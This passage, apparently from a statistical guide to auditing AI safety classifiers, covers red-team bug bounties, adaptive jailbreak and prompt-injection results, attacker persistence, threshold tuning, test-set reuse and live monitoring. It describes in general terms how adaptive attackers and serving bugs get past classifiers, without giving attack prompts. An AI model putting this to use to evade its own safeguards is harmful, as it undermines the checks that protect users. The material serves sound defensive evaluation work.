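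Qiu recommends a pilot with at least 15 sources, such as templates or questions. With 15, predictions of how much clustering would increase the standard deviation were mostly within 16% of the correct value, but with six they could be 38% too low. Pilot questions shouldn't reappear in the main test in another form.

A very small pilot can give a badly wrong estimate of the variance. Hong and colleagues illustrated their method on smartphone data from people doing everyday activities, with three people in the pilot and 25 in the main test. The standard error predicted from the pilot was about 0.01, but the actual standard error in the main test was 0.02, so the pilot had underestimated the variance by a factor of about four.

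Results from earlier systems can also serve as a pilot. On SWE-bench Verified, Qiu found that the results of three earlier systems were enough to predict the effect of clustering for a typical new one, though individual systems varied. A developer that has already run older classifiers on an attack set could use those results to estimate ρ without further testing, then recalculate it from the new classifier's results.

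A correlation estimated outside the main test also improves the final interval. When Qiu took ρ from a pilot and widened the ordinary intervals by the square root of the design effect, they contained the true value at least 93% of the time, even with ten templates. The correction worked less well for the chance of at least one success in 16 tries, where the intervals with ten templates contained the true value only 76% of the time. An auditor estimating how often a persistent attacker would eventually succeed is measuring the same kind of quantity, and so has reason to treat such an interval as too narrow.

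## Attackers who adapt to the classifier

A test on a fixed sample gives an error rate. Using that rate to predict what will happen after release takes an argument with three steps:

1. The test cases fairly represent the cases that the classifier will meet.
2. Those future cases do not change in response to the classifier.
3. So the classifier will make errors in use about as often as it did in the test.

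Whittle and colleagues ask for a dataset that represents the target population. They don't need to mention cases that adapt to the model, because a blood clot doesn't change in response to its score.

A test sample can be unrepresentative even when attackers don't adapt to the classifier. In a small test in *AdaptiveGuard* (2025), the open guard model LlamaGuard-8B blocked 72% of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts. It did substantially worse when the testers disguised the same prompts in three ways missing from its training. Testers can make the sample more representative by adding disguised prompts, but no sample can solve the problem of attackers who look for whatever the classifier misses.

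Suppose the classifier catches 95% of possible attacks, and 1,000 attackers each pick one at random. After each round, attackers whose attack worked keep using it, and the rest pick a new one at random. The classifier catches 95% of harmful traffic in round 1, 60% in round 10 and 8% in round 50. It still catches 95% of possible attacks, as it did in the test, but by round 50 most attackers are using attacks it misses.

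If half of the blocked attackers gave up after each round, sensitivity would fall even faster, to 72% by round 3, because the attackers who leave are the ones the classifier was catching. Yet only about 95 of the 1,000 would ever get through, compared with nearly all if nobody gave up. Sensitivity in live traffic is therefore a poor guide to how well the classifier protects against attackers who adapt. It is more useful to know whether a working attack exists and how much effort it takes to find.

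The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025). The effort required varied a great deal. Of two systems released six months apart, one took an expert 10 minutes to jailbreak using a publicly known weakness, while the other took experts more than 7 hours and required them to develop a new attack.

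### Repeated attempts

Sharma and colleagues ran a random tenth of the queries from their bug bounty through the prototype that participants had attacked, and about 0.5% got a harmful answer. If an attacker makes *n* independent attempts and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.005 and *n* = 500, this is 0.92. Half of all such attackers would succeed within about 138 attempts.

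Five hundred attempts is not many. In a later campaign, red-teamers made about 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or about 114 an hour. At that pace, 500 attempts would take less than four and a half hours.

The chance of at least one success in 500 attempts stays below 10% only if the classifier's miss rate is below about 1 in 4,700. By the rule of three, showing this takes about 14,200 independent attempts with no successes. If the attacker makes ten times as many attempts, the tester needs ten times as many too.

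Real attempts are not independent, so assuming they are can overstate or understate an attacker's chance of success. Suppose attempts at the same question have a correlation of 0.1, as in the clustering examples, and success rates across questions follow a beta distribution (a standard curve for proportions). Most questions would then be almost impossible and a few would be easy, and an attacker with one random question would have about a 17% chance of succeeding in 500 attempts. Attackers who learn from their failures would succeed sooner than the independent calculation predicts. If they learned enough from each failure to raise the next attempt's chance of success by 1% of its value, half of them would succeed within about 87 attempts instead of 138.

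### Static and adaptive tests

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions that an outsider hides in material the model will read). Most of the defenses' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defense and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

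Against two of the defenses, a fixed set of attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, while an adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time. A larger fixed set would only have made the estimate of the low rate more precise.

These results don't carry over directly to a cascade like Anthropic's. At least half of the 12 defenses were special prompts or retrained models, not separate classifiers. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers plenty of computing power to test whether each defense could be broken at all, so the study is strong evidence that attacks exist but only weak evidence about how difficult they are.

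Recent models do much better, but their remaining failures follow the same pattern. AI4I's *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, and a panel of three judge models rechecked every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks, and fixed disguises almost never worked. Most successes came from attacks that revised themselves after each failure. A version of the study by Franco (2026) also covers Fable 5.1.

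An average over attack families can hide one that succeeds far more often than the rest. If three families succeed 0.1% of the time and a fourth succeeds 10% of the time, the average is about 2.6%, but an attacker who knows these rates will use the fourth. The tester therefore needs a precise estimate for the most successful family.

The highest observed success rate among several attack families tends to overstate that family's true rate. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts with each of 20 families, and every family has a true success rate of 2%. There is about a 65% chance that at least one family will show a rate of 5% or more. The tester should test the apparent worst family again on fresh attempts before reporting its rate.

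*GuardVal* (2025) suggests that a fixed test may rank systems incorrectly, as well as report attack success rates that are too low. In its adaptive test of language models, most models withstood the first round of attacks, and stopping there would have made them all look strong. The final ranking differed from the rankings on static benchmarks.

### Vulnerability counts

Human red-teamers routinely adapt their attacks, so their results are closer to what an auditor wants. Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems by counting high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of eight questions. They divided each count by the number of red-teaming queries because some systems were tested far more than others.

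| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per million | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-generation pair of classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0 to 32.0 |
| Single exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1 to 32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade without a probe | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9 to 20.5 |
| Production cascade with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1 to 28.1 |

The paper does not give these intervals. They work like the exact interval for a proportion but use the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare, independent events. For a count of 1, the limits on the expected count are 0.025 and 5.57. Dividing both by 198,000 queries gives 0.1 to 28.1 per million.

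The production cascade has the lowest rate, and Cunningham and colleagues call its results the strongest of the four. But suppose it was really no harder to break than the last-generation pair. Each of the 14 vulnerabilities found in those two campaigns would then have had a 198/893 chance, about 22%, of turning up in the production campaign. The probability that one or none did is

0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.15

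The one-sided *p*-value is 0.15, so the counts are not clear evidence that the two systems differ. The production cascade's true rate could be anywhere from less than 1% of the older pair's rate to 1.8 times that rate.

More testing would probably have settled the question. If the production campaign had continued to 695,000 queries at the same rate, it would have found three or four vulnerabilities, and the *p*-value would have been between 0.01 and 0.03. Estimating the rate itself takes many more queries. At 5 vulnerabilities per million queries, it would take about 3 million queries to estimate the rate to within 50% of its value, and about 19 million to estimate it to within 20%.

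The evidence is a little stronger for exchange classifiers, which all three newer systems use. Together they had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and comparing this with 13 in 695,000 gives a one-sided *p*-value of about 0.045. That is borderline, and the grouping was chosen after the results were known.

All of these calculations assume independent queries, but someone sending 114 queries an hour is mostly refining a few ideas. If the 13 vulnerabilities in the older pair were variations on five ideas, counting ideas instead of vulnerabilities would raise the *p*-value from 0.15 to 0.60.

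The campaigns also differed in ways that no interval captures. The four systems guarded three different models. For both cascades, Cunningham and colleagues replaced four of the eight questions, showed red-teamers sample questions with their grading rubrics, and raised the top prize to $35,000. These changes should have made successful attacks more likely. But the researchers also paid less for attacks that answered only some of the questions, which may have discouraged reports of partial successes. They also stopped charging queries against participants' credits, which encourages people to send more queries per idea and so lowers the rate per query even if the system is no safer.

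The denominator also depends on the classifier. It includes only queries from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, a filter meant to exclude people using the free access for other purposes. A stricter classifier puts more users above 5%, so it can raise the query count and lower the apparent vulnerability rate.

The two-stage cascade shows that a campaign can greatly underestimate what attackers can do. In 569,000 bounty queries, nobody found an attack that got the system to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. By the rule of three, the rate of such attacks should have been below 5.3 per million queries. Yet Cunningham and colleagues note that expert red-teamers outside the bounty program found universal jailbreaks for this system, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

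The bound was valid for the bounty participants but didn't apply to people with different skills and tools. Sharma and colleagues similarly describe the participants in their own bounty (405 invited, about 183 active) as only a subset of potential adversaries.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the production cascade either, but with 198,000 queries the same rule gives a bound of 15 per million, which is weaker statistical evidence than the two-stage cascade had before experts broke it. The production cascade did meet a more demanding standard, though, because no attack on it answered all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model.

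### Time to the first success

Hours of work are a more natural measure of an attacker's effort than queries. The one high-risk vulnerability in the production cascade took 30 hours to find, which Cunningham and colleagues describe as the highest minimum discovery time of any system. But the system with the fewest discoveries will tend to have the highest minimum. If discovery times were exponentially distributed with a mean of 30 hours, the fastest of 13 discoveries would take about 2.3 hours on average, while a single discovery would take 30. Because their time measures depend more on the amount of testing than the vulnerability rate does, Cunningham and colleagues treat the rate as their main result.

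Discovery times also leave out everyone who found nothing. The production campaign found one vulnerability in about 1,736 hours. If the chance of success per hour was constant, the exact interval for the average effort per vulnerability runs from about 310 to 69,000 hours.

Survival analysis is the branch of statistics for such data. Its name comes from studies of how long patients live, and its main concern is censoring, which happens when a study loses track of someone before the event occurs. Here the event is a red-teamer's first success, and a red-teamer who stops without one is censored. The Kaplan–Meier method estimates the probability of no success by time *t* as

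*S*(*t*) = Π (1 − *dᵢ* / *nᵢ*)

where *nᵢ* is the number of people still trying just before the *i*th success time, *dᵢ* is the number who succeed then, and the product covers every success time up to *t*.

Suppose ten red-teamers attack a system. Three succeed, after 12, 30 and 45 hours. Five give up, after 5, 10, 20, 20 and 40 hours. The other two are still trying when the campaign ends at 60 hours. Then *S*(45) is 7/8 × 4/5 × 2/3, or 0.47, so the estimated chance that a red-teamer breaks the system within 45 hours is 53%, even though only three of the ten did. With so few people, the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 98%.

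Whittle and colleagues extend their sample-size method to outcomes of this kind. If the study follows everyone to the chosen time, each outcome is known and the usual formulas apply. If it doesn't, they replace each person's yes-or-no outcome with a "pseudo-observation":

*N* × *F*(*t*) − (*N* − 1) × *F*₋ᵢ(*t*)

*F*(*t*) is 1 − *S*(*t*), and *F*₋ᵢ(*t*) is the same estimate without person *i*. In the example, leaving out the red-teamer who quit after 5 hours doesn't change the estimate, so that person's pseudo-observation is 0.53. In effect, the method assumes that someone who quit almost immediately would have had the average participant's chance.

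That can be reasonable for patients, because someone who moves to another city is probably about as likely to have a clot as someone who stays. Red-teamers often give up because they are getting nowhere, so their chance of success was probably below average and the method overstates how easily people break the system. The method could also understate this if the most skilled people leave early for better-paid work. In the example, the true figure at 45 hours would be 30% if none of the five quitters could have succeeded by then, and 80% if all of them could.

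Whittle and colleagues call their assumption of uninformative censoring a pragmatic choice and accept that it may fail. They suggest calculating pseudo-observations separately for groups of patients with similar predicted risks. A tester could group red-teamers by how many questions they had answered when they stopped, but each group would need several successes. The four campaigns above had 21 vulnerabilities in total, whereas the clinical example had about 365 events among 3,600 patients.

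A tester could avoid most of the problem by paying people for a fixed number of hours, whether or not they make progress. If about 10% of red-teamers would break a system within 40 hours, estimating that share with an interval 10 percentage points wide takes 138 people and up to 5,500 hours. That is expensive, but Sharma and colleagues estimate that their bounty took 4,720 hours, though active participants averaged only 26 hours each.

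In *Helpful to a Fault*, Talokar, Tarun and colleagues (2026) used an automated attacker to test whether AI agents would help with harmful tasks over several turns. It tried up to ten strategies for each of 176 prompts, with at most ten turns per strategy, and stopped at the first success. Because the attacker was automated, it didn't quit before reaching these limits. Censoring therefore came only from the budget and carried no information about how close the attacker was to succeeding.

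They measured time as the number of strategies tried and summarized the results by adding up the share of prompts broken after one strategy, after two, and so on. Suppose one system fails on 40% of prompts at the first strategy and no more after that, while a second fails on another 4% with each new strategy. Both have a 40% success rate after ten strategies, but the sum is 4.0 for the first system and 2.2 for the second, because the first breaks sooner.

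The same data give the hazard, the chance that the next strategy works after all the earlier ones have failed. The figure of 0.92 for 500 attempts assumed a constant hazard of 0.5%. If the hazard falls because the easy requests break early, there should be fewer late successes than a constant hazard predicts. The results still apply only to the attacker in the test, and a person might learn things between attempts that the program doesn't.

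AISI's times are harder to interpret because each comes from breaking one system once. If times to success were exponentially distributed, a ratio of about 40 between two single times would have a 95% interval from roughly 1 to 1,600. The type of attack is probably better evidence that the second system was harder to break, because the first was broken through a public weakness and the second with a new attack. Times also vary by subject. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, gives jailbreak times of 5 hours for requests about biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests.

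FAR.AI, a research organization, measures the cost of attacks in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each broken for less than $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack. For those two, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000. That figure is censored too, because it is a minimum for the attacks FAR.AI tried, and an attacker with a better method might pay less.

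### Forecasting rare failures

A tester can sometimes predict failures that are too rare to appear in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that a model's replies to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that fails once may work on the thousandth try. It defines a prompt's elicitation probability as its chance of producing the harmful output, and studies how the highest such probability grows with the number of prompts.

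They found that −log(−log *p*) rises roughly in a straight line with log *n*, where *p* is the elicitation probability that only 1 prompt in *n* exceeds. They fit the line to the ten highest values in the test and extend it to larger *n*. For example, suppose 1 prompt in 100 has a probability above one in a million, and 1 in 1,000 has a probability above one in 10,000. Each tenfold increase in *n* then multiplies −log *p* by two-thirds. The line predicts that 1 prompt in 100,000 will have a probability above about 1.7%, although no prompt in a test of 1,000 came close to that.

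When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% of the forecasts for the single riskiest prompt were that close. These forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. If a forecast of 1.7% is within a factor of ten, the true value could still be anywhere from 0.17% to 17%. An attacker would need about 400 tries for an even chance of success at 0.17%, but only about 4 at 17%.

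The method also has practical limits for an auditor. The main experiments used probabilities read directly from the model, and outsiders often can't see those probabilities. Estimating them by repeated sampling took at least 100 replies for each of 10,000 prompts.

The forecasts concern attackers who don't adapt. Jones and colleagues drew the test prompts and the "deployment" prompts from the same source and varied only the number of prompts. They note that real adversaries may adjust to the model, but they leave that problem to later work. Their method can therefore estimate what happens when a million people send the kinds of attack already in the test set, but not what happens when one of them invents a new kind.

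### Unsophisticated misuse

One reply is that most people who misuse a chatbot are not red-teamers. They ask a plain question or paste in something they found online, and leave if it doesn't work, so a fixed sample of such requests represents them well. AISI gives this reply some support, since it expects a novice to take far longer than its experts to develop a comparable attack. The classifiers' developers also worry mainly about non-experts who want help with weapons, not specialists who could manage without it.

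But a few persistent people can account for most of the successes. Suppose 990 people each make one attempt and 10 people each make up to 500, all with an independent 0.5% chance per attempt. About 5 of the 990 will succeed, along with about 9 of the 10. The fixed-sample rate gives the chance of success for the 990 who try once, but not for the 10 who make up about two-thirds of the
successful attackers.

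Unsophisticated users can also copy attacks from sophisticated ones. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) cites research that identified 131 jailbreak communities on platforms such as Reddit and Discord. Once somebody posts a working attack, users who couldn't have found it themselves can use it, and a test set collected before the post will overstate how many of those users the classifier catches.

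The reply probably holds better for some harms than for others. For common, relatively mild harms such as harassment, ordinary users account for most of the total harm, so a rate measured on a fixed sample is a reasonable measure. For help with a biological weapon, one determined person might matter more than a thousand casual users.

A developer can partly check this by looking in its logs at what people do after a block. If almost all people stop or change the subject, the fixed-sample rate should describe that traffic fairly well. If many send new versions of the same request, the developer can have reviewers label a sample of those later attempts and compare the classifier's sensitivity on them with its sensitivity on first attempts. The check will miss people who open a new account after each block, who are likely to be the most determined attackers.

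## Classifiers that change and test sets that are reused

External validation tests a finished model, with a fixed threshold, on data that were not used to build it. Developers of safety classifiers break these conditions when they choose a threshold using the same cases they later report results on, deploy a different version from the one they tested, or retrain the classifier after the test.

### Thresholds chosen on the test data

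Sharma and colleagues tuned their thresholds on a jailbreak dataset and reported results on 5,681 attempts held out from training. The paper describes those attempts as a subset of the jailbreak dataset, so they may also have been used to choose the thresholds. Cunningham and colleagues combined pairs of classifiers using the weights that gave the lowest attack success rate on the test set.

Choosing this way makes a classifier look better than it is. Suppose a developer tries 20 settings that all truly miss 5% of harmful cases. Their measured miss rates will differ only by chance. If the errors in those measurements are independent and roughly normal, the lowest of the 20 will on average be about 1.9 standard errors below the true 5%. With 457 harmful cases, the standard error is about 1 percentage point, so the developer would report a miss rate of about 3.1%.

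Settings tested on the same cases share much of their luck, which reduces the bias. If their errors have a correlation *r*, then

optimism = *e* × SE × √(1 − *r*)

where *e* is the expected maximum of that many independent standard normal values. The table gives the average reported miss rate when the true rate is 5% and the test has 457 cases.

| Settings compared | *e* | Reported rate, *r* = 0 | Reported rate, *r* = 0.9 |
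|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 4.4% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.4% | 4.2% |

The optimism in Anthropic's two papers is probably small, because neighbouring thresholds flag nearly the same cases. Cunningham and colleagues also found that equal weights were close to the best for their main combination of a probe and a classifier, and a result at equal weights involves no tuning of the weights. They compared loss functions, amounts of smoothing and numbers of layers on the same exchanges, so the 1.4% attack success rate is for the best of several probes. But with about 7,000 exchanges, even the best of 20 independent designs would look only about 0.3 percentage points better than it was.

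Tuning also distorts the measured false positive rate. Suppose a developer sets the threshold at the sixth-highest score among 5,000 harmless conversations. Five conversations score above it, so the measured rate is 0.1%. On new conversations from the same source, the rate will average 0.12%, and 95% of such thresholds will have a true rate between 0.04% and 0.23%. If the developer instead sets the threshold to flag 50 of 50,000 harmless conversations, the range narrows to 0.08% to 0.13%.

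The simplest remedy is to split the sample, choosing the settings on one part and reporting results only on the other. If a developer splits 914 harmful cases equally, the 457 left for the report give an interval about 1.4 times as wide as all 914 would. Related cases, such as variants of one question, have to stay in the same part, or the developer will have tuned the threshold partly on the test. Cunningham and colleagues correctly separated their training and test exchanges by red-teamer, but they would have needed a third group for choosing the weights.

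### The tested version and the deployed version

The red-teamers in the 2025 bug bounty attacked an early prototype, whose 44% refusal rate was far too high for real use. Sharma and colleagues then replayed a sample of the bounty queries against an improved version that had a refusal rate of about 1.74%, and fewer attacks succeeded than against the prototype. They caution that the red-teamers had not specifically targeted the improved version. Someone attacking that version would look for different gaps from those the red-teamers looked for in the prototype.

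A public demo in February 2025 partly filled this gap. According to Anthropic's updated announcement of the classifiers, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours attacking a system that guarded against chemical-weapons questions. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but four people did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The announcement doesn't give the demo system's refusal rate, so it's unclear how closely that system matched the version that raised refusals by 0.38 points.

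A single success in the demo is little evidence that the demo system was weaker than the prototype, which had gone an estimated 4,720 hours without a universal jailbreak. If the two had been equally hard to break, a single success would have occurred in the demo 44% of the time. The demo also had fewer questions and gave attackers instant feedback from an automatic grader.

The code around a classifier can matter as much as the classifier. Sharma and colleagues traced one bounty report, which at first looked like a universal jailbreak, to a bug that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the reply.

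Even without a bug, a test on complete replies can miss failures that occur when the classifier scores a reply as the model writes it. In a check on 10,000 attacks, the system blocked 96.7%, but in 117 of the blocked attacks, the user would have seen harmful text before the cutoff. Counting those as failures raises the maximum failure rate from 3.3% to about 4.5%.

In Anthropic's later cascade, replacing the guarded model requires training a new probe, and the old probe's error rates are weak evidence of the new probe's. An auditor should therefore record the versions of the guarded model, classifiers, thresholds and serving code, and test them together.

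### What survives a retraining

Anthropic announced an 85% cut in biology-related fallbacks on 7 August 2026. To achieve this, it rewrote the constitution for Fable 5's biology classifier, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research content, but the post gives no figure for sensitivity.

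The launch version, which blocked almost all biology queries, probably caught nearly every harmful request that was recognizable as biology. An auditor can infer almost nothing about its replacement from this. Suppose 100 of a million biology queries are harmful, and the old classifier flagged all of them while the new one flags 150,000. Those 150,000 could include all 100 harmful queries or none, because harmful queries are too rare to noticeably affect the total.

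How much of the old evidence survives depends on what the developer changed:

- **Only the threshold.** The scores stay the same, so an auditor who saved them can calculate the new sensitivity without running anything.
- **The classifier's training.** The labelled cases are still useful if they stayed out of the new training data, but the auditor has to run them again.
- **The constitution.** Some labels may now be wrong, and experts have to recheck the cases near the line.

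Hours of red-teaming on an earlier version of a classifier are the least informative evidence about the current version, because the attackers were adapting to the earlier one. Replaying their successful attacks shows whether the developer fixed known problems, but finding new ones requires more red-teaming.

Running both versions on the same harmful cases is much cheaper than testing each on its own sample, for the same reason that pairing helped with refusals. Suppose both versions catch 95% of cases but disagree on 4%, half in each direction. The auditor wants an 80% chance of showing that sensitivity has fallen by less than 2 percentage points, with at most a 2.5% chance of wrongly approving a version that has lost that much. The number of cases is

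*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.04 / 0.02² ≈ 785

With separate samples, each version of the classifier would need about 1,860 cases. If the versions disagreed on only 1% of cases, testing both on the same 200 or so cases would be enough. These numbers are for independent cases, so a test set built from variants of a few questions has to be larger.

Medical regulators have faced the same problem. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, explain that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had previously approved only "locked" algorithms, which do not change after approval. In 2019 the agency proposed letting a company specify in advance what it might change and how it would check each change. If the FDA approved that plan, the company could release updates without a separate review.

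If each new version only has to be nearly as good as the last, small losses add up, a problem known in drug trials as "bio-creep". Feng, Emerson and Simon simulated a developer whose updates alternated between losing 2.5 percentage points of sensitivity while gaining 1.25 of specificity, and the reverse. Every update was within the allowed loss of 5 points, yet each pair of updates lowered both measures by 1.25 points. Comparing each version with its predecessor let both measures decline steadily.

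Comparing every version with the original limits the total decline, but it lets a developer lose all later gains. In a second simulation, where versions first improved and then alternately worsened and improved, this policy did worst of those with any real test. The safer policies required each new version to be acceptable when compared with every previously approved one. For a safety classifier, that means keeping the old versions, or at least their decisions on the test cases. If each update were compared only with the previous version, ten updates that each lost 1.5 percentage points could all pass a test that allows a 2-point loss, and sensitivity would fall from 95% to 80%.

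### Using one test set many times

A developer who retrains often will want to test on the same harmful cases each time. Sharma and colleagues recommend an evaluation set for "hill climbing", making repeated changes and keeping those that raise the score. They also advise updating the constitution when evaluations reveal weaknesses. This approach is sensible, but it gradually makes the evaluation set part of the training. Cunningham and colleagues warn that relying solely on synthetic benchmarks can lead to overfitting on limited test cases.

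The resulting error can be much larger than the optimism from choosing among 20 settings. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training cases, 10,000 test cases and 10,000 variables unrelated to the outcome. The analyst kept variables that seemed to predict the outcome in both sets and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on the test set, although its true accuracy was 50%. This gap of about 26 standard errors arose because the classifier combined hundreds of small chance correlations.

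Their remedy, called Thresholdout, limits what the analyst learns from the test set:

1. The analyst submits a classifier, and the program calculates its score on the training set and on the test set.
2. If the two scores are close, the program returns only the training score.
3. If they differ by more than a set amount, it returns the test score with random noise added, and deducts one from a budget.
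4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the cutoff in step 3, so the analyst can't work out the test score by trial and error. In the simulation, the method prevented the overfitting with the same 10,000 test cases.

The proven guarantee requires far more test cases. Taken literally, the simpler of the paper's two bounds requires about 55 million to answer 100 questions to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence and a budget of ten. For 100 classifiers fixed in advance, a standard bound requires about 1,700. Dwork and colleagues say that the settings needed for the proof are not meant for direct use, but an auditor who uses looser settings loses the guarantee.

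In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues, some of whom work at the FDA, aimed for a method that would be practical with medical sample sizes. Their test gives the developer only a yes or no for each update. In one simulation, the original model was already the best possible, and the developer tried to exploit a test set of 100 cases over 50 updates. Testing each update at the 10% level without correcting for reuse approved at least one worse model 75% of the time. The corrected methods kept this rate to the intended 10%.

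The simplest correction divides the 2.5% error rate among all the tests that could have happened, which keeps the total chance of a wrong approval at 2.5%. The developer's second update may depend on the first answer, the third on the first two, and so on, so ten updates allow 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 possible tests. Dividing the error rate among them raises the 1.96 in the earlier formula to 4.06. The table applies this correction to ten updates.

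| How the auditor tests ten updates | Harmful cases needed |
|---|---|
| A new test set for each | 13,300 |
| One test set, yes-or-no answers, updates may depend on earlier answers | 2,400 |
| One test set, all ten versions fixed in advance | 1,330 |

Reusing a test set with yes-or-no answers therefore requires less than a fifth as much test data as using new test sets. Better corrections use the similarity between successive versions and reassign the unused error allowance after each approval. In a simulation with 800 test cases and up to 15 updates, an average of two updates passed with the simple correction and 5.5 with the best new method, most of them real improvements.

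All of these calculations assume that the developer sees the answers but never the cases. This is hard to arrange for a classifier that runs on the developer's servers, because every test prompt passes through the server logs. An auditor could run the test in an environment the developer can't read, or get a binding promise from the developer to keep the prompts out of training. If neither is possible, the auditor should treat each case as used up once the developer could have seen it, and plan for the 13,300 cases.

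### Monitoring after release

Continuous monitoring would catch changes that a one-time test can't, but ordinary confidence intervals are valid only for a single look at the data. Suppose reviewers label the same number of flags each month and recalculate a 95% interval for PPV from all the labels so far. Over ten months, the chance that at least one interval misses the true value is about 19%. If the reviewers raise an alarm whenever the interval excludes last year's PPV, they have that same chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed.

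Feng, Emerson and Simon used repeated confidence intervals in their simulations. These intervals are wide enough to contain the true value at all planned looks with the stated confidence. For ten equally spaced looks, a common version replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with 2.56, which requires about 1.7 times as many labels to reach the same width at the final look.

If the number of looks isn't known in advance, one simple approach is to allow the *k*th look an error rate of 5% / (*k*(*k* + 1)). These rates add up to at most 5% however long the monitoring lasts. By the tenth look the multiplier is 3.51, and achieving the same width takes about 3.2 times as many labels as an ordinary interval, or roughly 1,230 flags instead of 385. More refined methods exist, but any interval that allows unlimited looks is wider than an ordinary one for the same number of labels.

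Neither method allows for a classifier that changes partway through. If a developer retrains in month six, an interval based on all ten months describes a mixture of two classifiers. The reviewers have to start again from the update or show that the versions make nearly the same decisions. Feng, Emerson and Simon describe a similar limit when the population changes so much that the ranking of models keeps shifting, because earlier data are then a poor guide to the future. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) addresses this harder case with a policy that repeatedly selects among candidate versions to keep the cumulative loss low.

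Hospitals can detect a model's misses more easily, because many outcomes eventually become known whether or not the model predicted them. If a patient whom the COVID-19 model classified as low-risk deteriorates, staff can see it. A harmful conversation that a safety classifier fails to flag usually leaves no visible sign, so sensitivity can fall unnoticed.

The classifier also changes the data available to evaluate it. When it cuts off a reply, reviewers never see the rest and may not be able to tell whether it would have been harmful. Feng, Emerson and Simon describe a medical version of this problem, in which the result of a cancer blood test changes what patients and doctors do next, which may make the true outcome impossible to measure. A shadow deployment, in which the classifier scores replies without cutting them off, avoids the problem but lets harmful replies through.

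To monitor sensitivity, an auditor can send known harmful cases through the live system regularly and after every update. This tests the thresholds and serving code in use. With 73 new cases a month, each month's confidence interval would be about 10 percentage points wide, which is narrow enough to detect a drop from 95% to 70% but not a drop to 92%. To detect the smaller drop, the auditor would have to pool results from many months, and the classifier would have to stay the same throughout.

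## From an estimate to an audit decision

To pass or fail a classifier, an auditor needs a confidence interval, even a narrow one, to fall entirely on one side of the highest tolerable miss rate. In the earlier test where the classifier caught 434 of 457 harmful cases, the interval for its miss rate ran from 3.4% to 7.4%. If the limit is 10%, the classifier passes easily, and a smaller test would have been enough. If the limit is 5%, the auditor can't tell whether the classifier meets it, because the interval includes rates above and below 5%.

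The number of cases needed for a decision depends mainly on how far the true rate is from the limit. An audit needs about 180 cases to have an 80% chance of confirming that a classifier with a 5% miss rate is under a 10% limit. It needs about 2,700 if the miss rate is 4% and the limit is 5%.

The limit on the miss rate is a policy choice and can't be derived from the test. At the running example's prevalence, a 1% miss rate would let through 1,000 harmful conversations in every billion, and someone should decide whether that is acceptable before the auditor sees any results.

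### Acceptance rules

A simple acceptance rule is to pass the classifier if the one-sided upper 95% confidence bound on its miss rate is below the limit. Under this rule, a classifier whose true miss rate is at or above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing.

If the limit on the miss rate is 1%, 299 cases with no misses are enough to pass under the exact form of the rule of three, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%. An auditor who used the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval would need 368.

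This rule is hard on good classifiers. One that misses only 0.5% of harmful cases, half the limit, gets through 299 cases without a miss 0.995²⁹⁹ of the time, or 22%. To give it a better chance, the auditor has to permit some misses and test more cases. With *n* cases and up to *c* misses permitted, a classifier with a true miss rate *m* passes with probability

P(pass) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *mᵏ* (1 − *m*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, for *k* from 0 to *c*

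where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases out of *n*. For each *c*, the auditor finds the smallest *n* that keeps this probability at or below 5% when *m* is 1%, then checks how often a classifier with a miss rate of 0.5% would pass. Permitting 11 misses takes 1,818 cases and gives just under 80%. Permitting 12 takes 1,941 cases and gives 82%.

| Cases | Misses permitted | Passes if true miss rate is 0.1% | 0.25% | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |
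|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 47% | 22% | 5% | 0.2% |
| 1,049 | 5 | Over 99% | 95% | 57% | 5% | Under 0.1% |
| 1,941 | 12 | Over 99% | Over 99% | 82% | 5% | Under 0.1% |

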